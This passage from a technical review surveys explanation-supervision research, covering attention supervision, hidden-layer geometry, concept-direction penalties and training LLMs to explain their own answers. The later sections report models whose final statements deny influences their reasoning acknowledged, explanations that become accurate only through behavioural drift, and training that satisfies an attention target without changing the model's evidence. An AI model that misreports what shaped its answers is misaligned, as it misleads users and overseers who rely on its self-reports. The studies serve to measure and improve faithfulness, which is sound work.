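Ferreira and colleagues tested the same classifiers on full-length film reviews, Yelp reviews of businesses, and reviews from IMDB and Amazon. The table gives macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for positive and negative reviews. For the full-length reviews, it also gives the standard deviation between seeds.

| Training | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
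|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Joint, attention | 94.3 | 93.1 ± 2.4 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Joint, rollout | 94.1 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Joint, input times gradient | 94.1 | 91.1 ± 3.4 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
| Constrained, attention | 94.5 | 90.6 ± 4.8 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Constrained, rollout | 91.1 | 89.6 ± 2.7 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
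| Constrained, input times gradient | 91.6 | 75.8 ± 15.1 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

Joint attention supervision raised the average score on all four unfamiliar datasets, mainly because fewer runs generalised badly. The gains are small compared with the variation between seeds, and only the gain on Yelp is more than twice its standard error.

The two constrained whole-model penalties clearly changed the attributions, and both lowered the score on every dataset. Input times gradient did worst, lowering the score on full film reviews from 91.0 to 75.8, with a very wide spread. Only about one run in three lowered both losses, so the researchers had to train extra models to get 15 results.

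One likely reason accuracy drops is that rationales leave out words that a classifier needs. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, found that some human rationales don't contain enough information for the prediction, and that matching them as closely as possible isn't always best for accuracy. In *REFER* (2023), the model's performance on its main task fell as the share of training examples with human rationales rose.

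A close match on the training domain also may not carry over to other text. On full film reviews, top-layer attention had a plausibility of 70.0 in the ordinary model and 68.8 in the model with constrained attention. The full reviews averaged 786 tokens, compared with about 25 for the training sentences.

Developers can't use plausibility to pick the run that will generalise best either. Across runs, Ferreira and colleagues found no clear link between a model's F1 score on unfamiliar reviews and the plausibility of its attributions, even when they measured both on the same reviews.

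### Gaming or ordinary regularisation

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that training lowered the local penalty by changing the attention it measured, while leaving implausible evidence in the lower layers, which it didn't measure. The results by layer support this conclusion. However, it explains only why the map improved without the evidence changing, not why the scores on unfamiliar reviews rose.

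Ordinary regularisation might explain the rise. An extra loss can stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, whatever the loss is meant to teach. Shrestha and colleagues found this in visual question answering, where irrelevant image regions helped as much as relevant ones. In the sentiment classifiers, the gains didn't follow plausibility. Joint rollout hardly changed any attribution, yet raised the average score on the four unfamiliar datasets by 0.8 points, almost as much as the 0.9 points from joint attention. Constrained attention matched the rationales more closely but lowered the average by 0.3 points.

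A simpler possible explanation is that Ferreira and colleagues tuned each kind of training separately, so the ordinary models are not exact controls. They trained the ordinary models with a learning rate of 0.00003 for up to 25 epochs. Joint attention used a learning rate of 0.00002, and joint rollout ran for at most 15 epochs. Either difference could affect how well a model generalises.

Training with random rationales would help separate these explanations, but Ferreira and colleagues report no such control. The evidence from other tasks is mixed. Stacey and colleagues found that shuffled targets did worse than no supervision, which counts against regularisation as a general explanation. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained hate-speech classifiers with either human rationales or randomly sampled tokens. Macro-F1 was 0.906 with human rationales and 0.904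 with random tokens in Portuguese, but 0.682 and 0.659 in English. The study used one seed and tested on familiar data. In English, the overlap score for explanations was slightly higher with random tokens (0.557) than with human rationales (0.539). That would be odd if the random tokens were unrelated to the human rationales and both models were scored against the same reference, so the control may be weaker than it sounds.

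Training can meet an attention target without improving the model's behaviour, and a larger model shows this more clearly. *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to increase a measure of how its attention responds to the examples in a prompt. Training brought the measure to within 0.5% of its maximum, but the model's answers were hardly better with matching examples than with mismatched ones. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 0.371 to 0.279, and its attention shifted sharply to tokens with little meaning. The target was not a human rationale, and the evidence comes from one model, with most baselines run on a single seed.

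### Supervising a single head

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, supervised one attention head in BERT. As they raised the penalty strength from 0 to 100, that head's overlap with human rationales rose from 0.019 to 0.572, while macro-F1 stayed about the same. They got similar results whichever head they chose in the upper half of the network. This may be because the classifier doesn't depend on any single head, so one could be trained to produce an explanation with little effect on the predictions.

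Their tests of faithfulness gave conflicting results. Comprehensiveness measures how much a model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed. Their model scored 0.417, below the 0.447 of a published BERT model without attention supervision, even though their model's overlap with the rationales was four times as high. But the words their model highlighted were more often sufficient on their own. Keeping only those words slightly raised its confidence, whereas the published model lost some confidence in the same test.

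Such concentrated attention may also make the attention map easier to attack, because its low entropy loosens the limit on how far an attack can move the weights.

The same experiment shows why it matters to compare against an otherwise identical model trained without the penalty. Eilertsen and colleagues describe a loss of fairness, because their model was worse than earlier BERT models at separating toxic from normal posts that mention identity groups. It scored 0.714, against 0.762 for the published model without attention supervision. But their own models scored between 0.711 and 0.722 at every penalty strength, including zero. Since the gap was there without the penalty, the penalty probably didn't cause it.

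They also list results for an older recurrent network with and without attention supervision. With supervision, the network's attention rose from 0.643 to 0.841 on a score for how well an attribution ranks the marked words. LIME, a non-guided method that removes words and fits a simple model to the changes in the output, rose only from 0.650 to 0.685. Ferreira and colleagues found the same pattern in a different architecture and on a different task.

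### Results across tasks and models

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested last-layer attention supervision more widely. They fine-tuned four models of 110 to 160 million parameters on 14 versions of tasks such as sentiment, hate speech and argument detection, with three seeds each. The table shows the number of task versions on which the average F1 score rose, and the number on which the rise was consistent across resampled runs. The last column shows the change in F1 on recognising arguments about topics absent from the training data.

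| Model | Average rose | Consistent rise | Arguments on new topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 5 | +14% |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 3 | −7% |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 2 | −3% |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0 | −3% |

BERT's F1 score on new topics rose from 0.69 to about 0.79, a much larger gain than any in the sentiment experiments. Argument classifiers tend to overfit to the vocabulary of particular topics, and the rationales may have steered BERT away from that vocabulary. But Kamp and colleagues didn't compute non-guided attributions, so it isn't known whether BERT relied on different words after supervision. The other three models did worse on the same task. On film-review sentences, attention supervision gave no consistent gain for any of the four models, which agrees with the results of Ferreira and colleagues.

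Their main interest was sufficiency, which measures whether the rationale alone is enough for the prediction:

sufficiency = p(correct label, full text) − p(correct label, rationale only)

If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 for the full text and 0.9 for the rationale alone, sufficiency is −0.2, and the other words were lowering the model's confidence. A sufficiency of zero means that the rationale alone gives the same confidence as the full text. If attention supervision taught models to decide from the rationale, sufficiency should move towards zero. Kamp and colleagues tested BERT and Pythia and found that the values instead moved further from zero, varied more, or both. This behavioural test supports the conclusion of Ferreira and colleagues without relying on any attribution method. It has its own weakness, because a rationale cut out of its sentence is often ungrammatical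 and unlike anything in the training data.

Kamp and colleagues expected rationales that suffice on their own to be the most useful for training, but sufficiency did not reliably predict which tasks would benefit. For individual texts, predictions were more often correct when sufficiency was high, meaning that the words outside the rationale added a lot. They take this as a sign of how rationales and context interact, but part of the pattern follows from how sufficiency is calculated. With two classes, sufficiency can exceed 0.5 only if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text, so the prediction must be correct. Sufficiency below −0.5 likewise guarantees a wrong prediction. The paper reports these thresholds for BERT on argument detection.

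### Explanations that people prefer

Attention supervision can act more directly on the evidence if the layers below don't mix information from different parts of the text. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) used a classifier that encodes each sentence of a film review separately, then takes a weighted sum of the sentence vectors. A sentence with a weight near zero can contribute almost nothing, because its words don't affect any other sentence's vector. However, a sentence can still get a high weight because of the wrong words in it.

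Strout and colleagues compared two versions of this classifier, one of which learned its weights from human rationales. For 166 reviews that both versions had classified correctly, crowd workers saw the three sentences with the highest weights from each. The workers preferred the explanation from the version trained on rationales for 43% of the reviews and the other for 20%, and judged the two equal for the rest. The study did not test faithfulness.

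They also looked at the few reviews that both versions got wrong. The version trained on rationales tended to highlight sentences supporting its wrong answer, while the other version more often highlighted sentences supporting the correct answer. They call the sample too small to be conclusive. If the pattern holds, training on rationales could make a classifier's mistakes harder for a reader to notice.

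## The geometry of hidden representations

Each layer of a network turns an input into a vector of activations. In a layer with 512 units, that vector is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a test set becomes a cloud of points. The layer's geometry is the shape of that cloud, meaning how far the points spread in each direction and which inputs lie close together. An explanation penalty can change this shape without changing any prediction. That matters to anyone who later reuses the layer for another task, for example by training a new classifier on top of it.

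### Measuring a layer's geometry

A cloud of activations may be very thin in most directions. The participation ratio, or effective dimension, estimates how many directions it fills. It uses the variances λᵢ along the cloud's principal axes, which are perpendicular directions ordered by spread. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) applies it to hidden activations in this form:

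effective dimension = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

If n variances are equal and the rest are zero, the result is n. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) calls it a softer version of a matrix's rank, because the result falls gradually as one of the variances shrinks.

A layer with two units might map four inputs to the activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each unit has variance 1, so the effective dimension is 2² / 2 = 2. If training shrinks the second unit's activations to a fifth of their size, its variance falls to 0.04 and the effective dimension falls to 1.04² / 1.0016 = 1.08. The four points now lie close to a line, although the layer still has two units and gives each input a different vector.

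Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers, which can belong to different networks. Researchers run the same inputs through both and subtract each layer's average activation. For each layer, they then fill a table with the dot products between the activations of every pair of inputs. As *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) explains, each entry measures how similar that layer makes two examples. With K and L for the two tables, CKA is the cosine between them:

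CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

In the original layer above, the representations of the first two inputs have a dot product of 0 with each other and 2 with themselves. After the second unit shrinks, these dot products become 0.96 and 1.04, so the two representations are nearly identical. The CKA between the two versions of the layer is 0.73.

*REAR* (2025), a paper on image generation, notes that rotating a layer's activations or rescaling them all by the same factor leaves CKA unchanged. The same is true of the effective dimension.

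CKA also gives little weight to directions with low variance. If the second unit's variance falls further, from 0.04 to zero, the layer can no longer distinguish the first two inputs. Yet the CKA between the layer before and after this change is 0.999.

CKA also depends only on the inputs supplied, not on how the layer responds to changes in them. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found uniformly high CKA, even between networks that were insensitive to different changes in the input. Other measures have different weaknesses, but *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) compared several on the same images and found that the choice of measure made little difference to how similar robust networks appeared.

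### A smaller readout or flatter features

The chain rule shows why an input gradient says so little about geometry. Suppose the last hidden layer has activations h(x) and the readout, the final set of weights, turns them into a logit z = w·h(x). With J for the table of derivatives of the hidden units with respect to the input, the gradient is

∇ₓz = Jᵀw

Training can lower a penalty on this gradient by shrinking the readout w, which leaves the hidden layer unchanged. It can also make the hidden units respond less to the input, which shrinks J and flattens the cloud in some directions.

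In the following example, two independent inputs, both with variance 1, each feed a separate hidden unit, and the logit is the sum of the two units. The penalty applies only to the second input, and training reduces the gradient for that input from 1 to 0.2.

| Network | Weight into second unit | Weight out of second unit | Gradient for second input | Effective dimension | CKA with twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
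| Untreated twin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Smaller readout | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Flatter features | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.08 | 0.73 |
| Some of each | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 1.38 | 0.83 |

The last three networks compute exactly the same function, x₁ + 0.2x₂, so they have the same accuracy, confidence, heat maps and resistance to attack, and no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them. But if a developer freezes the hidden layer and trains a new readout to recover the second input, the new weight must be 1 in the network with the smaller readout and 5 in the one with flatter features. Weight decay penalizes the square of the weight, so the penalty is 25 times as large in the second network.

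Plain gradient descent would produce the last row. When the two weights are equal, the penalty and any prediction loss that depends only on their product each push equally on both weights, so they shrink together. In a deep network, how the shrinkage is split will depend on the starting weights, the optimiser and any weight decay.

Attribution priors that use input gradients leave the same choice open, because those gradients also depend on both J and w. Attention weights don't depend on the final readout, so attention supervision has to change the supervised layer or the layers below it, although the lowest layers may change little.

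### Measurements in trained networks

A brief literature search found no measurements of CKA or effective dimension before and after training with a gradient penalty, an attribution prior or attention supervision. Dembinsky and colleagues evaluated their image classifiers in four ways, all of which concerned predictions or attribution maps. It is therefore unknown how much of the effect of explanation penalties comes from changes to the readout and how much from changes to the features.

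The closest evidence comes from adversarial training, which also shrinks input gradients. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) compared CLIP, which matches images with text, with two versions fine-tuned to resist attacks. The first block of the robust versions had very little similarity, as measured by CKA, to any layer of the original. Later layers that did match often matched a layer at a different depth. In one robust version, the first block's attention had shifted to the same uninformative regions, such as blank backgrounds, whatever the image showed.

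Large changes in geometry can therefore accompany resistance to attack, and they can start in the lowest layers. But the fine-tuning changed only CLIP's image encoder, so there was no readout to shrink, and it used altered images, which a gradient penalty doesn't. So the result doesn't show whether a classifier with a trainable readout would shrink that readout or change its geometry under a gradient penalty.

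### Penalties along a hidden direction

Some explanation penalties apply directly to a hidden layer. This helps when the unwanted feature, such as a colour cast, has no fixed place in the image, because a pixel mask would have to cover the whole picture.

A concept activation vector (CAV) represents a concept as a direction in a layer's activation space. It points from the activations of examples without the concept towards those of examples with it. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, compute it from the activations a(x) and labels t, which are 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not:

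h = Σₓ (a(x) − average a)(t − average t)

This points in the same direction as the difference between the average activations of the two groups. The penalty then measures how much the output changes when the activations move a little that way:

explanation loss = (∇ₐf · h)²

Here f is the part of the network above the chosen layer. During fine-tuning, Dreyer and colleagues freeze the chosen layer and everything below it, since the concept's direction would otherwise change. The geometry of those layers therefore stays fixed, and the penalty can only change the layers above.

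The experiments tested three networks on four datasets with shortcuts such as a timestamp, a change in brightness or a visible collar. On test images with the shortcut, the penalty raised accuracy in all 12 cases, by 10 to 28 percentage points. On images without it, accuracy fell by at most 5.5 points in ten cases and stayed the same in two.

The penalty along the hidden direction showed its clearest advantage over a pixel-level penalty on hand X-rays, where the shortcut was extra brightness. When every test image was brightened, the image network VGG-16 had 49.8% accuracy. The pixel-level penalty, the "right for the right reasons" loss with a mask over the whole image, left accuracy at 49.8%. The hidden-direction penalty raised it to 77.7%, while accuracy on clean X-rays stayed at 78.8%. The hidden-direction penalty lengthened training by about 20%, compared with 73% for the pixel-level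 penalty, because its backward pass stops at the hidden layer.

### Choosing the direction

Many researchers take the concept activation vector (CAV) from the weights of a linear classifier that detects the concept. Those weights can point in a different direction from the concept itself. Suppose one hidden unit has the activation c + n and another has n, where c is the concept and n is unrelated variation, such as skin tone. A classifier with weights (1, −1) cancels n and detects the concept perfectly. But adding the concept to an image changes only the first unit, so the concept's true direction is (1, 0), 45 degrees from the classifier's weights.

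A penalty along (1, −1) would fail here. A readout with weights (1, 1) has no gradient in that direction, so its penalty is zero, but its output still rises by the full amount when the concept appears. The difference between group averages gives the correct direction because n averages out.

Dreyer and colleagues checked this by adding shortcuts to images and recording how VGG-16's activations changed on average. The cosine similarity between that average change and the CAV was over 0.9 when the CAV was computed as a difference of averages, and below 0.6 when it came from the linear classifiers.

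However, penalising the right direction can lower clean accuracy more. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, inserted timestamps into some photographs of skin lesions. With timestamps on every test image, a ResNet-18 had 54% accuracy. A penalty along a linear classifier's direction raised this to 59% and lowered clean accuracy from 84% to 82%. A penalty along the difference of averages raised it to 73% but lowered clean accuracy to 76%. In the two other networks, clean accuracy fell less, by one or two points.

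### Overlapping concepts

Clean accuracy can fall because one direction often carries information about several concepts. Suppose a useful concept has the direction u = (1, 0) and an unwanted one has h = (0.8, 0.6), so the cosine between them is 0.8. A readout with weights w = (1, 0) outputs 1 for the useful concept and 0.8 for the unwanted one.

If developers delete everything along h from the activations, the readout behaves as if its weights were

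w − (w·h)h = (0.36, −0.48)

Its response to the unwanted concept is zero, but its response to the useful one has fallen from 1 to 0.36. That second response would fall only to 0.75 if the cosine were 0.5, and not at all if the directions were perpendicular.

Training can limit this damage by adjusting the readout. Weights of (1, −1.33) give an output of 1 for the useful concept and 0 for the unwanted one. But this weight vector is 1.67 times as long as the original, so random noise in the activations disturbs the output 1.67 times as much. The closer the two directions are, the longer the weight vector must be.

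A concept can also be a shortcut for one class and legitimate evidence for another. In one of Dreyer and colleagues' experiments, a timestamp was a shortcut for the fish class "tench", but related features helped the network recognise a digital clock. Suppressing the timestamp for every class lowered accuracy on the classes that used such features. Penalising only the gradient of the tench output preserved accuracy on those classes.

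The risk is greater when nobody labels the unwanted concept. In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) assume that the hidden units most correlated with the label carry the shortcut. They train an encoder to represent factors such as colour and shape in separate units. They then add noise to each unit in proportion to its correlation vⱼ with the label, and train the classifier to give the same output with and without the noise. They prove that, for small noise, this acts as a penalty on the classifier's gradient with respect to each hidden unit j, weighted by vⱼ², plus a curvature term. The weight for a unit with a correlation of 0.72 is about 52 times the weight for one with 0.1.

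On coloured digits where colour always matched the label in training, the method raised accuracy with reversed colours from 0% to 70.3%. Digit shape alone allows at most about 75%, because a quarter of the labels were random errors. When colour was uninformative, the method lowered accuracy on familiar data from 74.4% to 68.8%, presumably because the most predictive units then encoded shape. The method also failed when the encoder mixed colour with other factors, and accuracy with reversed colours stayed near the 10% reached by ordinary training.

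### Editing activations instead of training

Some methods suppress a concept only when the model runs, by changing its activations and leaving its weights alone. One such method, projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC), replaces each activation vector's component along the CAV with the average for images without the concept. The later layers aren't retrained to adjust to this change, so the calculation for overlapping directions predicts more damage than a training penalty would cause.

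Dreyer and colleagues compared the two on skin lesion images, where they created a shortcut by hiding a text message in the lowest bits of the pixel values. The table shows percent accuracy on clean images and on images with the message.

| Network | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, message | Penalty, clean | Penalty, message | Edit, clean | Edit, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.2 | 34.9 | 74.3 | 57.0 | 75.1 | 49.0 |
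| ResNet-18 | 81.8 | 56.8 | 78.5 | 71.2 | 60.8 | 59.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 | 62.9 | 78.7 | 75.6 | 19.7 | 29.6 |

The edit did far more harm than the penalty in two of the three networks. In VGG-16, it reduced clean accuracy slightly less than the penalty did, but it also removed less of the shortcut's effect.

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) looked for the overlapping directions behind such losses in accuracy. In a ResNet-18 trained on skin lesions, the direction for light reflections also responded strongly to clean images with pale skin or white patches, features that may matter for the diagnosis. In a dataset of artificial bird images, they added a green box to a third of one class's training images and relabelled those images as the other class. The box's direction then overlapped with that other class's features, and suppressing it lowered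 accuracy on clean images from 98.8% to 40.1%.

Their remedy is to apply the edit only when the model predicts a class linked to the artefact and a separate detector finds the artefact in the image. They tested it on images of skin lesions with three real artefacts: reflections, plasters and skin markings. The second set of test images had a reflection pasted onto every picture.

| Network | Clean, no edit | Clean, always edited | Clean, conditional edit | Reflections, no edit | Reflections, always edited | Reflections, conditional edit |
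|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 79.2 | 20.1 | 56.8 | 27.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.0 | 50.1 | 45.1 | 50.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 84.4 | 57.9 | 51.7 | 63.0 |

Applying the edit only when the conditions were met restored nearly all the lost accuracy on clean images. On images with reflections, this lost most of the edit's benefit in VGG-16, where editing every image worked much better. Bareeva and colleagues attribute this to the conditions sometimes failing to trigger a needed edit. When the edit does run, it can still damage useful concepts in that image.

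### Separating the directions

Some of the overlap comes from the way researchers compute the directions. In Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, the concepts in a set of celebrity photographs had similar CAVs when they often appeared together, such as "beard" and "moustache". The method adjusts all the CAVs at once, with an extra loss for directions that aren't perpendicular. With C for the matrix whose rows are the CAVs, scaled to length one, and I for the identity matrix, the extra loss is

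‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Two concept activation vectors (CAVs) with a cosine of 0.8 add 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 to the extra loss, and perpendicular ones add nothing. After adjustment to reduce this loss, the CAVs were almost perpendicular and on average still detected their concepts about as well as before, though some did worse. When the loss was weighted too heavily, the CAVs became perpendicular but no longer matched their concepts.

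To test the effect on shortcuts, Erogullari and colleagues added timestamps mostly to photographs of blond people. They added white boxes to 50% of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. The difference between the averages with and without a timestamp therefore includes 0.4 times the effect of a box. If the two true directions are perpendicular and equally long, this alone gives the timestamp's CAV a cosine of 0.37 with the box's direction.

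Using the original CAV to suppress the timestamp at inference slightly improved accuracy on images with timestamps but significantly lowered it on clean images. With the adjusted CAV, the model did well on both.

This works when the overlap comes from concepts that appear together in the examples. It can't separate concepts that the network represents along similar directions, because adjusting a CAV doesn't change the network. In the earlier example with u = (1, 0) and h = (0.8, 0.6), the part of h perpendicular to u is (0, 0.6). Deleting everything along that direction from the activations protects the useful concept, u, but the readout still responds to the unwanted concept, h, with 0.8. Separating the concepts inside the network would require adding the extra loss to its training, which Erogullari and colleagues suggest as future work.

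## Language models trained on written explanations and internal readouts

A fixed formula computes a heat map from a network's current weights, so the map changes when the weights do. A language model's written explanation isn't tied to its behaviour in this way, because the model can learn to write almost any explanation. The model also uses the same weights to write explanations and answers, so training it to write a particular explanation can change the behaviour that the explanation describes.

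Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a hint that the answer is A. The model answers A with the hint and B without it, so researchers train it to write that removing the hint would change its answer to B. During this training, the model becomes less suggestible and starts answering B even with the hint. The explanation it was trained to write is now false, because removing the hint no longer changes its answer.

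Researchers get such labels by editing a prompt and running the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that does this for odd behaviour in real conversations. For example, the open model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small function in 26 of 30 attempts when the parameters were named "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Researchers need no heat map or human rationale to get the label, but it holds only for the model they ran.

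### The loss that holds behaviour in place

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to predict how removing one part of a prompt would change its response. In one task, that part was a hint in a multiple-choice question. In another, it was an instruction placed before a Reddit post, where the model judged whether the writer had behaved badly. In the last, it was a description of the user's role, which could affect whether the model refused a request. All the labels came from the model before training. The loss was

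total loss = explanation loss + λ × KL(starting model's answers ‖ current model's answers)

This reverses the usual joint objective, because the explanation is now the main task and the extra term protects the behaviour.

The extra term reduced the drift but didn't stop it. With the term, the share of hint questions on which the model gave the same answers as the starting model, both with and without the hint, settled at about 86%. Without it, the share fell to about 54%.

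Although every label described the starting model, the explanations described the current model better. On held-out hint questions, they matched the current model's behaviour about 88% of the time and the starting model's 78.5% of the time. Where the two models' correct explanations differed, the written explanation favoured the current behaviour 79% of the time on hint questions, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals. Without the extra term, the explanations described the starting model better.

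To check whether the drifted model's behaviour had simply become easier to describe, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the starting model on that behaviour and the drifted model's explanations. This copy predicted the drifted model's behaviour only 78.5% of the time, so the drifted model had an advantage in explaining itself.

### The patching test

Guo and colleagues then tested whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same activations. They took two questions with the same hint but different behaviour, and copied the activations at one layer and word position from the first question's run into the second's. They measured how far this moved the second run's logits towards the first's:

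shift = (patched logit − second logit) / (first logit − second logit)

If the logit is 2 in the first run, −2 in the second and 1 after the copy, the shift is 0.75. The researchers measured the shifts once while the model answered and once while it explained, then compared them across layers and positions. The correlation was 0.89 in the model trained with the extra term, 0.53 in the model trained without it and 0.20 in the starting model.

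A high correlation means that the same places in the network affect both outputs, but it doesn't show that one computation produces both. When the team compared the explanation with the model's answer to the question without the hint, the correlation appeared only when they copied activations in one direction.

It is also unclear when explanations start to follow the model's current behaviour. In one experiment, the team rewrote the labels at every step so that a chosen share agreed with that behaviour. The explanations followed current behaviour when at least 70% of the labels agreed with it. At 60% or less, they described neither the starting model nor the current one well. The model's answers had drifted about equally far in all these runs, which suggests that the labels' agreement with current behaviour matters more than the model's closeness to its starting point.

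Other results fit this account less well. The effect persisted when all the labels came from Llama-3.1-8B, whose correct explanations matched Qwen's on only 53% of questions, although accuracy on the current behaviour fell from 88% to 69%. A higher learning rate made behaviour drift further but also increased the current model's advantage. With LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, the effect appeared only when those matrices were fairly large.

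### Explanations after further training

The explanations also reflected changes that came from other training data. Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to multiple-choice questions about invented science while training it to explain its answers to ordinary questions. Although the model never saw explanations for the invented questions, it correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint for 90.5% of the invented questions it had trained on and 79.8% of new ones. A model with the same explanation training but no invented questions predicted these effects only at chance.

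The researchers repeated the test with four realistic additions to the training data: ordinary chats, warm replies that make a model more flattering, web text, and blunt refusals. In every case, the explanations matched the current model better than the starting model. They also matched the current model better than explanations from a model trained without the added data did. Developers could therefore use these explanations to notice unintended changes during training, at least for the kinds of behaviour the explanations cover.

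The model trained on refusal explanations and web text got worse at some tasks. Its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 82.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 54.5% to 47.8% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. No comparison model was trained on the web text alone, so the explanation training may not be the cause.

### Self-knowledge or knowledge of habits

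Karvonen and colleagues found less evidence that a model has special access to its own workings. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 24,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a prompt edit would change its behaviour, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the roles reversed. The training may therefore have taught each model facts about the target's behaviour that any model could learn. They suggest that, for a wider range of behaviours, a model may need more training data before it predicts itself better than another model can.

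Another experiment added a loss that penalises changes in the model's behaviour, applied to 1% of the training samples. Behaviour stayed almost the same, with a KL divergence of 0.03 from the starting model, but the model's predictions were no more accurate. The loss also prevented the damage that ordinary fine-tuning on the short answers had done to the model's ability to reason at length before answering. Developers could use this loss to add explanation training at the end, with little change to the finished model's behaviour.

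Training on full written explanations gave mixed results. The explanations helped weaker models predict what the trained model would do, but misled stronger models with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Behaviour that moves to fit the explanation

Drift can also exaggerate how much training appears to improve an explanation's faithfulness. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question. They rewarded the model's explanation for mentioning the insertion if and only if it had changed the answer. The correlation between mentioning the insertion and its influence on the answer rose from near zero to as much as 0.66.

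However, the labels came from the starting model and stayed fixed during training. Suppose a label wrongly marks the word "secretly" as influential for the current model. Training could make the model more sensitive to that word, so the explanation would become accurate because the behaviour had changed. Cheah and colleagues warn that their gains may partly reflect such drift, which they did not measure. The explanations also became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. Shorter explanations carry less risk of a wrong mention but give the reader less to check.

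In a separate experiment, models were trained to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed the answer. They improved at this, but still failed to mention the insertion's influence when asked to explain themselves.

### Stating what an answer relied on

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between a model's reasoning and the final statement users see. They gave models trivia questions with a suggested answer and asked them to end each reply with a line naming any supplied information the answer relied on.

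To label each case, they sampled four more answers without the suggestion. They labeled the suggestion influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer and at most one of the four new answers matched it. They labeled it non-influential if the model hadn't given the suggested answer, or if at least three of the new answers matched it. They discarded the remaining cases. For training, they kept the model's reasoning and answer and replaced only the last line with one that fitted the label.

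The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The score averages the share of influential suggestions that the model credits and the share of non-influential ones that it does not credit, so 0.50 is chance. Zhou and colleagues recomputed the labels for each trained model to avoid testing it against outdated behaviour.

| Training | Score of final line | Influential suggestions omitted | Non-influential suggestions credited |
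|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 100% | 1% |
| Acknowledgement in the reasoning | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Final line, shuffled labels | 0.50 | 78% | 22% |
| Final line, correct labels | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |

Scores for three other open models rose from 0.60–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Eleven leading commercial models without this training scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on a larger set of questions.

A simple rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two agree would also score well, at 0.76 to 0.89, because models rarely give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion swayed them. The harder test uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, so this rule scores at chance. On this test, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77.

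The model trained to acknowledge influence in its reasoning did not carry this over to the final line, which users see. It scored 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50 in the final line. Leaving the final line out of the training loss made no difference, so the model had not simply learned to write "none" there.

Training the final line caused the opposite problem. Among responses with a draft of the line in the reasoning, the final version contradicted the draft in 26%, up from 2% before training. In one case, a tag attached to the question wrongly named Fidel Castro as the leader whom Ramón Mercader assassinated. The model answered "Fidel Castro" and credited the tag in its reasoning, but wrote in its final line that it had relied on nothing.

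When the training covered only user suggestions, it also made the model's statements about other sources worse. The score for search tool results fell from 0.72 to 0.53, mainly because the model wrote "none" even when the result had changed its answer. Training on four kinds of source raised that score to 0.84 and helped with two kinds absent from training, but it barely helped with notes in the system prompt, where the score went from 0.62 to 0.63.

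### Side effects on the answers

The Qwen models' answers changed little. A wrong suggestion turned Qwen3-8B's correct answers wrong in 19% of cases before training and 18% afterwards. The training text contained the model's own answers, which probably helped keep its behaviour stable. But in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the same rate fell from 51% to 40%, so learning to report the influence of suggestions may also have made that model less suggestible.

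The results also depended on which text Zhou and colleagues applied the loss to. When they applied it only to the last line, the model learned to write that line but omitted the answer in 109 of 120 responses. Applying it to both the answer and the last line worked well.

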